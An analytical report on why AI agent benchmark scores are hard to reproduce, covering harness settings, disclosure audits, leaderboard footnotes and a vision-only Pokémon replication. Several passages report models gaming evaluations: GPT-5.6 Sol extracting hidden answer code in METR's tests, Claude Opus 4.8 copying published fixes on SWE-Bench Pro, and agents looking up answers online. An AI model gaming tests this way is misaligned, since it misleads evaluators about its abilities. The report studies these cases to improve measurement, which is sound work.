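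Under a time limit, an agent's token budget depends on how fast its model responds. The median limit on a Terminal-Bench task is 15 minutes. A model producing 50 tokens per second could write at most 45,000 tokens in that time, and one twice as fast could write 90,000. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, although it hasn't measured the effect. A laboratory can reserve hardware for its own evaluation, which outsiders can't easily do.

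Evaluators also have to decide how to grade runs that time out. Arjmandi's harness cancelled 81 runs after 20 minutes, and in 22 of them the code already passed the tests. The original plan was to count every timeout as a failure, but the grader scored whatever code existed at cancellation. The success rate over all 792 graded runs was 48.0%, and it would have been 45.2% under the planned rule, which requires the agent to finish in time as well as solve the problem.

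### The model behind the name

The system behind a model's name can differ between hosts and change over time. Several companies may host an open model, and some use quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and can change its output. Arjmandi used DeepSeek-V3.2 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts, and restricted requests to one host to keep the quantization level the same. Someone who repeated the evaluation with OpenRouter's default routing could get a different version without noticing.

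A replication should record the model's dated version and, for an open model, the host and the level of quantization. The provider may return the dated version in its identifier. A request for "gpt-5.5", for example, returned a version dated 23 April 2026. At least for models with dated versions, this identifier is more useful than asking the model to identify itself. Arjmandi asked DeepSeek several times when its training data ended and got three different dates. The study doesn't show how much the choice of host would change a score, because Arjmandi did not run the same model through several hosts.

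### What counts as success

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents on long tasks, got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon from the same set of runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In some runs, Sol exploited faults in the environment or broke the task's rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs.

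| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the success rate at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks. Counting those runs as successes moved the crossing point far beyond the longest task in the set, where METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable.

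Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have. Discarding the runs assumes the rest are representative, which is unlikely if the model cheated most on the tasks it found hardest. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

The rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. A horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, while a horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to all three models. METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could also change the estimate.

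Figures from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, suggest that counting cheating as failure can greatly understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cursor found that it had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would lower the score to 32%. When Cursor hid the code's version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied the answer, so rerunning the test with such restrictions gives a better estimate of its ability than reclassifying the old runs.

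Faults in the benchmark may account for some of the remaining 14-point drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If some of the tests reject correct solutions that differ from the published fix, an agent that copied the fix would pass tests that an agent with its own correct solution could fail.

The required answer format can also change a score. In FrontierMath Erdős, a correct proof in ordinary mathematical language earns nothing until the agent translates it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a proof within the $300 limit and still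 fail because formalising it would exceed that limit.

Later runs of that benchmark may not measure the same thing, even with the budget and grader unchanged. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Future models may see those solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to compare newer and older models only on conjectures that were still open when the newer models' training data ended.

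## Why can an unpublished harness not be rebuilt from its description?

Suppose a laboratory describes a run in one sentence: "The agent attempted the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro with a command line and a file editor, and had at most 250 turns per task." Many published scores come with less detail. Two programmers working only from this sentence could still write quite different harnesses that both fit it.

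| Setting the sentence omits | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Long output from a command | Keeps the first 10,000 characters | Keeps the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 |
| Slow commands | Stops them after 1 minute | Stops them after 10 minutes |
| Badly formatted tool calls | Count as turns | Don't count as turns |
| Full context window | Drops the oldest messages | Replaces them with a summary |
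| The code's version history | Stays in the container | Removed before the run |

In one task, the project's tests take three minutes to run and print 40,000 characters, with the failed tests listed at the end. Harness A stops the tests after a minute, so the model never learns which ones fail. Even if they finished in time, A would cut the list from the output. In harness B the model sees the list and can correct its work. On another task A may have the advantage, because there the model can search the version history for the developers' own fix and copy it. Nobody could work out from the sentence which harness would score higher or by how much.

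Five settings with two options each allow 32 different harnesses, and real harnesses have more settings and more options. *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, cites a source-code survey of 13 open-source coding agents. Each agent had between 0 and 37 tools, and between them they used seven compaction methods and five basic loop designs. Even mini-swe-agent, one of the smaller harnesses, has about 9,000 lines of Python, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Its code and prompts are public, so anyone can recover all of it from a name and version number, but for an unpublished harness, outsiders have only the description.

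The settings a description omits can change an agent's score by many points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All three used the same containers and grader and allowed 50 steps of up to two minutes each. The first and simplest had no compaction and no procedure for retrying failed tool calls. The second added both and used shorter tool descriptions. The third also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5%, 56.5% and 65.5% in the three harnesses, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5 points between the first and the third.

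Each of those scores is the average of two runs. If scores on these tasks vary between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found for the whole benchmark, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.4 points. GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points is then very unlikely to be luck, and a gain of 8.5 points is about 2.5 standard errors. But the simplest harness was deliberately bare, so two competent rebuilds from the same description would probably differ by less.

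### What benchmark papers disclose

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, measured how much of this information papers provide. They began the study after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had since come to point to different code. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which score to cite.

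The audit covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and AgentBench, and four that introduced static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions without tools. One auditor read each paper and its public code repository, then scored the paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields. A paper's overall score is the average over the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent papers | Static papers |
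|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, passes per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money spent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
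| Average score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the agents. AgentBench came closest, with an approximate number of calls to the model, but it gave no token counts or dollar amounts. Without the cost, a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand.

None of the eight papers fully identified its container image either. An image is a packaged copy of the operating system, programs and files that the agent works with. Several papers gave a tag, a label such as "latest" that the publisher can later attach to a different image. A digest would identify the exact image, because it is a long number computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, gives the command for building its image, but running it months later may produce a different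 image because the software it downloads may have changed.

Leaving out the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, would not raise their average. It would be 0.36 by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, although they suggest that the field pulls the average down. The gap between agent and static papers comes from the fields for identity, cost and failures, though inconsistent scoring explains part of the difference in the cost field. MBPP, a static set of programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got none for similar information. Giving MBPP no marks for this too would lower the static average to 0.59, which still leaves a wide gap.

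One weakness of the audit is that a single auditor scored the papers in one pass. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three of the scores. If three of the agent papers' scores moved by half a point in the same direction, the average for agent papers would be between 0.34 and 0.41, so this alone wouldn't overturn the result. The sample is a more serious weakness, because it contains only twelve papers, chosen because they were well known. For two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository, and may have missed details in the full text.

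### What fits in a footnote

These papers are about benchmarks, and laboratories' reports of their models' scores may disclose more or less. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi have the impression that companies report costs more often than academics do, but they didn't score any company reports. McFadyen and colleagues included company reports in their review and found that most sources left out token and time limits.

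The conditions behind a published score, if any are given, are often in a footnote. Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, tests models itself and publishes the results on a leaderboard. According to Morph (2026), a vendor of coding tools, the leaderboard has two important footnotes. An asterisk marks the models that ran in mini-swe-agent, while the others ran in an earlier harness. Grey type marks the models that had a cost limit and at most 50 turns, while the others had 250 turns and no cost limit.

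Both footnotes are informative, but the asterisk and the grey type disappear when someone copies a score into another table. Even people who consult the leaderboard can describe it differently. Morph lists three models with an asterisk on the public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 isn't among them. Future AGI, which checked the leaderboard about a month later, includes it.

A change in the conditions may also explain why GPT-5's score nearly doubled. *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, reports 23.3% for GPT-5 in SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding tasks. The later leaderboard lists 41.8%, with no asterisk. The later entry specifies high reasoning effort and the announcement may have used a different level, so reasoning effort could explain the increase, as could the turn limit. The description "GPT-5 in SWE-agent" fits both results, so it isn't enough to identify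 either.

The asterisk doesn't identify a version of mini-swe-agent, and Scale AI hasn't published which version produced each score. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro could search the code's version history for the correct solution until the maintainers fixed the problem in March 2026. Morph cites a user's test in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks. Without the version, readers can't tell which of the marked models had access to the solutions.

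### Three scores for Claude Opus 4.5

The name of a commercial product is no more precise. Claude Opus 4.5 has published scores on SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% with SWE-agent, and of both 49.75% and 55.4% with Claude Code.

The 45.9% comes from Scale AI's own test. The unrounded figure, 45.89%, matches 335 successes out of 730 tasks. One pass over all 731 tasks couldn't produce it, so one task may be missing.

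The 49.75% comes from *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026). Joobandi works for Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie and tested it against three competitors. With Opus 4.5, Auggie scored 51.80%, Cursor's agent 50.21% and Claude Code 49.75%. The post doesn't give the Claude Code version, any turn or cost limits, the effort setting or the number of runs.

Some of the missing details can be inferred from the scores. A single pass over 731 tasks can give 49.66% or 49.79% but nothing in between, whereas 1,091 successes in three passes give 49.75%. The scores of all four agents fit an average of three passes. Joobandi also writes that Auggie solved 15 more problems than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, but the percentages correspond to differences of 12 and 15, perhaps because the counts came from a different run.

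According to a note on the post's chart, Augment Code ran all four agents with an "identical harness". This must mean the evaluation harness, since the post's argument is that the agents' own harnesses differ. A reader who took it to mean the agent harness would misread the comparison.

The 55.4% is much harder to trace. A chart by Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, lists "Claude Code (Opus 4.5)" at 55.4% and labels the score as self-reported. Zhang and colleagues cite the same figure from the March version of Morph's leaderboard page. The entry had gone by June, judging by a copy hosted by Wombatech (2026), and Morph's page still lacked it in November. "Self-reported" suggests that the figure came from Anthropic, but Anthropic reported 51.6% for Opus 4.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's comparison, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so the run behind the 55.4% remains unidentified.

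Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.65-point gap between the two Claude Code scores, which would be more than two standard errors even with the greatest possible variation between runs. The version of Claude Code, the effort setting, the limits or the agent's access to published fixes could each have differed. Access alone could account for a gap of this size, since Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on the same benchmark when Cursor restricted that access. Nothing published shows which of these differed.

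The choice of figure changes how much the harness appears to matter. Zhang and colleagues use 55.4% and find that moving Opus 4.5 from SWE-agent to Claude Code adds 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point spread between six leading models in one harness. With Augment Code's figure, the move adds 3.9 points, less than that spread. Copying errors make this worse. Morph's *Augment Code vs Claude Code in 2026* (2026) repeats Auggie's 51.8% correctly but gives Cursor about 46% and Claude Code about 34.8%. The 46% may be SWE-agent's score attached to the wrong product, and the source of the 34.8% is unclear.

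A matching score doesn't show that an outsider has rebuilt the original harness. In Terminus-2, a public harness that gives the model only a command line, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost exactly what Anthropic had reported. But Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Opus 4.5's scores may have matched by luck, or because the two harnesses suited it equally well.

CAIS also tried to repeat three of OpenAI's scores with Codex CLI, whose code is public. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% where OpenAI had reported 57.7%, the mini version 50.7% against 54.4%, and the nano version 52.1% against 52.4%. Two runs of the same setup on 731 tasks would usually score within about 3.4 points of each other, so chance could explain most of each gap, although all three reruns scored lower. OpenAI may also have used a different version of Codex CLI, used different hardware, or allowed access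 to published fixes, which CAIS blocked.

Commercial harnesses change often enough that the version matters. Future AGI describes a study that kept the model fixed, ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI on 50 tasks, and traced changes in quality to the harness. But with only 50 tasks, the scores of 35 identical releases could spread over about 20 points by chance, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many times the study ran each release.

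### Why laboratories withhold harnesses, and what they could release

The most obvious reason for a company not to publish its harness code is that it believes the harness gives it a commercial advantage. Zhang and colleagues note that companies compete on the software around their models as well as on the models. Joobandi, for example, credits Auggie's lead to a search system that Augment Code was about to release as a product. But this reason doesn't stop every laboratory from publishing, since OpenAI competes in the same market and publishes Codex CLI.

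Publishing a harness can also leak test material. If its prompts contain worked examples from the benchmark, or its logs contain solutions, later models may be trained on them and agents may find them online. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. This is a good reason to withhold logs of secret tasks, but not a general description of the tools or the code for compaction.

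A laboratory could reasonably limit who receives a harness that helps a model find and exploit weaknesses in software, because an attacker would find it useful. That reason doesn't seem to apply to a harness for playing Pokémon or fixing ordinary bugs.

A harness may also depend on systems internal to the laboratory, such as its job scheduler or an unreleased interface to the model. Outsiders then couldn't run the code, although they could still read it to learn how long the context was or what triggered compaction. Public code has a milder form of this problem. Kapoor and colleagues found that several existing harnesses stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from its interface for the models o3 and o4-mini.

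Harness details may often go unpublished without anyone deciding to keep them secret. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that information about how the evaluations had run was missing, but none of it was false. They conclude that software that records the settings automatically would improve disclosure more than stricter peer review. They wrote code to do this for two public harnesses, using about 30 lines for each.

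A laboratory with a good reason to withhold its code can still release the system prompt and the tool schemas, which list each tool's name, inputs and description. These are short, and outsiders can answer many of their questions from them. They can answer more from full logs, which show what the model received at each step, including where the harness cut long output and what its summaries kept. If the tasks are secret, the laboratory can run the same harness on a few public tasks and release those logs.

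A laboratory can also publish a hash of its prompt, a fingerprint computed from the file in the same way as a container's digest. If the laboratory later releases the prompt or shows it to someone in confidence, the hash can be used to check that it hasn't been changed. But nobody can recover the prompt from the hash. The audit accepts either the full prompt or its hash, so a paper could get credit for a prompt that no outsider can use.

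The remaining option is to give an outside evaluator access to the harness under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could re-run the evaluation, change one setting at a time and publish the results without the code. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays for the work and whether the laboratory can block publication.

### A minimum record

The audit's five fields are a good starting point for a record that would allow a rebuild, but they were designed mainly for public harnesses. Its template has entries for the harness's name and version, a hash of the prompt, the names of the tools and the maximum number of steps, but none for compaction, retained reasoning or retries. Readers can use the version number to look these up if the code is public, but the record for an unpublished harness has to describe them. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card"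 that covers much of what is missing, with entries for how the harness manages the context, handles errors, checks the model's work and asks for permission.

The record below combines the two proposals with the logging that Kapoor and colleagues built into their evaluation software. It also includes the settings that changed scores in the cases above.

| Part | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, host and quantization; reasoning effort and sampling settings; date of the run |
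| Harness | Exact code version if public. Otherwise: full system prompt; tool schemas and error messages; rules for parsing, retries and shortening output; context limit; what triggers compaction and the prompt for the summary; treatment of private reasoning; any helper models; permission and stopping rules |
| Environment | Benchmark version and list of tasks; container digest, with the image still available; memory and processors; time limit per command; access to the internet and to version history |
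| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money; attempts per task, and how they were combined into one score |
| Grader | Code version and time limits; treatment of timeouts, crashes, missing tasks and rule-breaking |
| Results | Outcome of every task in every run; full logs; tokens and cost; number of failures of each kind |

Readers who know the date of the run can check whether the provider announced a change to the model around that time, but Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change models without notice.

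The grader's time limits are easy to overlook. Morph describes a reported fault in SWE-Bench Pro's public grading code. If tests run longer than 60 seconds on a local machine, the program stops waiting and counts the task as unsolved without showing an error. An outsider with a perfect copy of the agent's harness could lose points this way and blame the harness.

Full logs are the most valuable item, because outsiders can use them to test a rebuilt harness without calling the model. Testers feed the harness the model outputs and tool results from a recorded run, then compare the context it assembles at each step with the context in the log. If the rebuilt harness drops a message too early or words an error differently, the contexts will differ at that step. Random variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison, since the model's outputs are fixed. The test covers only situations that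 arose in the recorded runs, so a harness could pass it and still mishandle a crash that never occurred in them.

The logs can't reveal the whole setup if the provider handles part of the model's memory. For example, they can show that Codex passed on the model's encrypted reasoning, but not what that reasoning contained, so an outsider can't rebuild that part.

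## How can you tell whether a public harness keeps to the stated constraints?

Outsiders who can't rebuild an unpublished harness can still test a claim that a model can do a task under certain conditions, because they can use any harness that meets those conditions. But they have to verify that it does. The harness author's assurance isn't enough, since the author may have overlooked a single line in a prompt that helps the model.

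### Marking each constraint

The first step is to split the laboratory's description into conditions that a reader can check one at a time. The description of a SWE-Bench Pro run in the previous section contains three for the agent: a command line, a file editor, and a limit of 250 turns per task. Results don't belong on the list. Neither do words such as "simple" or "minimal", unless the laboratory defined them, because two readers could disagree about whether they apply to the same harness.

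The next step is to compare each condition with the public harness's code, prompts and logs. The code shows what the harness can send to the model. The prompts should be read separately, because a sentence such as "the exit is in the north" gives navigation help that searching the code for map functions would miss. The logs show what the model received in the run that produced the result, which may differ from what the current code would send.

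The evaluator then marks each condition as matched, looser, stricter or unspecified. In the SWE-Bench Pro example, a harness that allows 250 turns matches the limit, and one that allows 300 is looser. A harness with a command line but no file editor is stricter than the description. The description doesn't specify whether the project's version history stays in the container. For unspecified items, the evaluator should write down what the public harness does, so that readers who would have disallowed it can discount the result.

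Being stricter on one condition doesn't make up for being looser on another. If the description allows 250 turns, an agent with no file editor but 300 turns might solve a task on turn 280, which is over the limit however awkward the editing was. Part of such a result can sometimes be salvaged from the logs. If the agent solved a task by turn 250, the extra turns probably made little difference, although an agent that knows it has more turns may work differently from the start.

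### What a success or a failure can show

Once the marks are in place, the inferences are fairly mechanical.

| Public harness | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every constraint, or is stricter | Supports the claim | Doesn't refute the claim, since another matching harness might succeed |
| Undercuts a constraint | Doesn't support the claim, since the extra help may have been decisive | Counts against the claim only if extra help never hurts |

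A success in a stricter harness still supports the claim, because the model only went without optional help. If the description allows a file editor and the model completes the task without one, it has still done so under the stated conditions. The success doesn't confirm the laboratory's exact score, which came from a different harness.

If a successful run used something the description doesn't mention, the conclusion should include it. For example, if the harness supplied a notebook, a well-supported conclusion is that the model can do the task from screenshots with a notebook. Whether the laboratory made the same claim depends on how one reads the description.

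A model's failure in an undercutting harness doesn't prove that it would also fail without the extra help, because the help itself may have caused the failure. For example, a map given to a model in a maze may contain an error, or take up so much of the context that the harness drops older messages sooner. Instructions meant to help can also steer a model away from a method that would have worked. On CORE-Bench Hard, the specialised harnesses that Kapoor and colleagues tested didn't always beat the generalist one.

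### The conditions of the FireRed run

In the role-playing game Pokémon FireRed, the player explores towns and routes, trains creatures for battle and must earn badges by beating eight gym leaders. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it published a time-lapse video of the model playing the game to the end. According to the caption, the model used only raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger Qingze Hu quotes another phrase from the announcement, "a minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic didn't publish the harness.

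The caption contains four conditions others can check: screenshots as the only view of the game, no maps, no navigation aids and no extra game-state information. "Minimal" has no definition, so others can't check it.

Hu wrote a public harness of about 800 lines around an emulator, a program that runs the game on an ordinary computer. Each turn, the model receives one screenshot, enlarged by repeating each pixel, and the text of its own notes. The model can then press the console's buttons or rewrite its notes. Every 20 turns, the model writes a summary and the harness deletes the rest of the history, including the images.

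Many other Pokémon harnesses give the model much more help. Hu examined nine well-known public harnesses and found only one that limited the model's view of the game to screenshots. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Several of the others read the player's coordinates from the emulator's memory and put them in the prompt, and one never sent the model the screenshot. On Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic's public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had text from the game's memory and a navigation tool.

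The table compares Hu's harness with the one from that stream, as Hu describes it, and with a hypothetical version of Hu's harness that adds a text map of the surrounding area every turn.

| Condition | Hu's harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's harness on the stream | Hu's harness with a text map (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots as the only view of the game | Matched | Undercut: adds text from the game's memory | Undercut |
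| No maps | Matched | Unclear | Undercut |
| No navigation aids | Matched | Undercut: has a navigation tool | Undercut: a map helps the model plan a route |
| No extra game-state information | Matched | Undercut | Undercut if the map comes from the game's memory |
| Memory (unspecified) | The model's own notes and summaries | A knowledge base, which a second Claude helped to maintain | The model's own notes and summaries |

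A success with the text map would therefore not support Anthropic's claim, even though the harness would meet all four conditions without the map.

The marks for Hu's harness are based on Hu's description and the full prompt. Hu's code stops the run if a message to the model contains anything other than one image and one block of text. This checks only the type of content, so it wouldn't detect coordinates written inside the text block. Someone who wanted to confirm the marks would also need to read the text in the logs, which is possible because Hu has published the code, the complete log and all 2,000 screenshots.

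Hu says the harness matches or "undercuts" every constraint, meaning that it gives the model less help, which is the opposite of how this report uses the word. Where Anthropic's description didn't specify a condition, Hu aimed to choose the harsher option, such as a single attempt and a game that keeps running while the model thinks. But the harness gives some help that the description doesn't mention. It waits for the screen to stop changing before it takes a screenshot, so the model rarely sees half-printed text. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness discards it and prompts the model again.

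Hu's own figures also cast doubt on whether the game kept running. The session lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes, but according to Hu the game's clock advanced by only about 19 minutes. The prompt also said that the game advances only when the model acts. Either the emulator was paused for most of the session or the clock figure is wrong. Unless the code shows otherwise, this removes one of Hu's reasons for calling the harness stricter. It is still consistent with Anthropic's description, which doesn't rule out pausing, and pausing probably matters little in a game where not much happens until the player presses a button.

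The announcement, as Hu quotes it, also contrasts Fable 5 with earlier Claude models, which struggled with FireRed even when their harnesses gave them additional tools. This suggests that the older models would also have failed with screenshots alone, provided the tools didn't hinder them. Running an older model in Hu's harness would be a better test. Hu did this informally with Claude Opus 4.8, but reports only that it never pressed more than three buttons at a time.

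### How far the replication got

Hu ran Fable 5 on 13 July 2026, using a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. The model finished the game's first errand by turn 278, at a cost of $7.24, and reached the city with the first gym by turn 1,381. It won the first badge by turn 1,785, when the total cost was $65.40. The run ended at Hu's limit of 2,000 turns, with the model on the route beyond that city. The total cost was $73.50.

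This supports the claim that Fable 5 can reach the first badge under Anthropic's four conditions. One badge out of eight doesn't support Hu's further claim that finishing the game at this pace is a question of budget and not of capability. Hu names three later areas that are notoriously hard, and a model that gets stuck may stay stuck however many turns it has. In the same harness, Fable 5 spent 763 turns on the Chinese version of another game in the series, Pokémon Crystal, without getting past the first route, although Hu's restarts sent it back to the beginning three times.

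The cost of the full game is also uncertain. Hu compares the 19 minutes on the game's clock with the 25 hours a person needs, and concludes that finishing would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum. Scaling by that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* later puts the same progress at about 10% of the main story, which implies 20,000 turns and about $735. Both calculations assume that the model would keep up its early pace.

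Hu also contrasts the FireRed badge with VideoGameBench, a benchmark on which the best models, playing from raw screenshots, completed less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal. Hu's own Crystal run is a closer comparison because it uses the same game, and in that run Fable 5 also barely left the starting area.

### Help in the prompt

The prompt for the FireRed run contained no directions or facts about Pokémon, but it did contain advice. Hu wrote that the model got a blank space for notes and devised its own headings, but the system prompt printed in the same post specified "location, objective, team, key learnings". Hu noticed this on rereading the code. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu calls the checklist scaffolding because it meant the model didn't choose for itself what was worth remembering.

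The button tool's description also recommended sequences of one to five presses, so that the model could check the result on the next screenshot. Other lines told the model to skip introductory films that repeat, to stop repeating an action that has failed, and to doubt any note that the game has frozen. That last rule came from an earlier run, in which a small model noted that it couldn't move in any direction and then relied on the note for more than 1,800 turns.

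This advice doesn't include a map, a navigation aid or information about the state of the game, so it breaks none of the four conditions. It might be more than "minimal" allows, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much advice Anthropic's own prompt contained.

It's also unclear whether the advice helped. To test the notes rule, Hu ran another model, Kimi K3, on FireRed twice, for up to 2,000 turns each. The first run used the checklist. In the second, the prompt let the model choose the content and format of its notes, warned that the model would forget anything it left out of a new version, and set a limit of about 1,000 tokens.

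With the checklist, Kimi rewrote its notes 160 times, averaging about 700 characters. In one rewrite it deleted the record that it had delivered a parcel and restored an old instruction to fetch it. The harness had deleted the older history, so the notes were the only record, and the model spent about 470 turns on an errand it had already finished. Without the checklist, it rewrote its notes 69 times, at about 2,000 characters each, and permanently marked the errand as done. The longer notes raised the cost from $16.60 to $22.85. They also preserved the model's mistaken conclusion that some roadside trees were steps it could climb. The model marked this as hard-won knowledge and then ignored what the screen showed.

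These runs show how a rule meant to keep notes tidy could make a model lose hundreds of turns. We can't tell from them which rule is better, because they are single runs with different starting creatures and Hu doesn't report how far each one got.

On 7 August, Hu ran Fable 5 on Pokémon Sapphire with the new notes rule and without the advice on button presses. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model won its first badge at about turn 1,110, for $50.23, some 700 turns earlier than in FireRed. The average number of presses per turn rose from 3.34 to 4.26, and the longest sequence from 8 to 13. If those averages apply to the turns before the first badge, the model pressed about 4,700 buttons to win it in Sapphire and 6,000 in FireRed. Roughly half the saving in turns would then come from longer sequences, and the rest from fewer presses.

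Hu attributes the faster progress mainly to the two changes in the harness. But both were made at once, and the game changed too, so we can't tell from the run how much either one contributed. The original advice may have held the model back. If it did, a failure in Hu's first harness would have been even weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim than you'd expect from how bare the harness was.

### Do self-written notes fit "vision-only"?

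A model can probably satisfy the claim of playing by vision alone only if it is allowed notes, although a strict reader could object that notes are text. In Hu's run, a typical turn added about 1,100 tokens to the history. At that rate, a context window of one million tokens would fill after about 900 turns, about halfway to the first badge. A model needs some way to carry information forward to finish the game, and Anthropic's run presumably had one.

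"Vision-only" makes more sense as a limit on what the model can learn from the game. Any game information in the model's own notes first reached it through a screenshot. Anthropic doesn't list notes among the things it removed, and on the same launch page it reports giving Fable 5 file-based memory for another game, Slay the Spire. It doesn't say whether the FireRed run used notes, summaries or both, so notes are best marked as unspecified but compatible with the description.

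On the same reading, "no maps" rules out maps that the harness supplies, but the model may draw its own. In a later run, Fable 5 added a section headed "MAP" to its notes and recorded the positions of doors and corridors. The same text would violate the condition if a person had written it beforehand or the harness had filled it in from the game's memory. To tell the difference, a reader has to check in the logs that the notes started empty and that only the model edited them.

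Notes can also affect how many attempts a result reflects. In the Crystal run, the notes survived each restart but the game progress did not, so the model began again with what it had learned. A success on the fourth start would have shown that the model could finish after three practice attempts. The FireRed run doesn't have this problem because it started from a new game and ran without interruption.

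### What the recalled walkthroughs change

After the FireRed run, Hu read the log and found that the model had known much of the game in advance. At turn 78, its notes contained a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and take it back in exchange for a device called the Pokédex. The parcel first appeared in the game 141 turns later. The model also recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. The screen was in Chinese, but the notes used the English place names found in guides.

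This happened even though the system prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon games. Hu had counted that rule among the features that kept the test clean. But an instruction can't remove the model's knowledge of the games, so the rule shouldn't count as making the harness stricter.

The recall doesn't break any of Anthropic's conditions either, because they limit what the harness may supply, and this knowledge came from the model's training. But the run shows only that Fable 5 can combine a remembered route with what it sees on the screen. It is much weaker evidence that the model could find its way through an unfamiliar game, which a reader might easily take "vision alone" to imply.

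Hu then looked for a game the model couldn't have memorised and chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game built on FireRed and released in January 2026. Hu ran Fable 5 on it for 2,000 turns. The estimates of how long a person would need for the same progress are Hu's own, and the counts of "blocked" come from the model's text, not from the game.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
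| Progress after 2,000 turns | One badge, on the way to the next city | Partway through the first mission of the prologue |
| Time a person would need | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

The model learned to battle and catch creatures, and it won a rematch after writing a plan. Its main difficulty was navigation. At turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where the player can heal the team, and walked on. At turn 1,570 it was given a task that required going back there. By the end of the run it was still guessing where the town was.

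This is what one would expect if the model relied heavily on remembered guides in FireRed, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Hu considers the new game's opening maze much harder than FireRed's first town. Hu had also rewritten the prompts by then, and it is unclear from the post which version this run used. The game wasn't wholly unfamiliar either. The player's base is a warehouse from the original FireRed, and the model remembered that it had doors with passwords.

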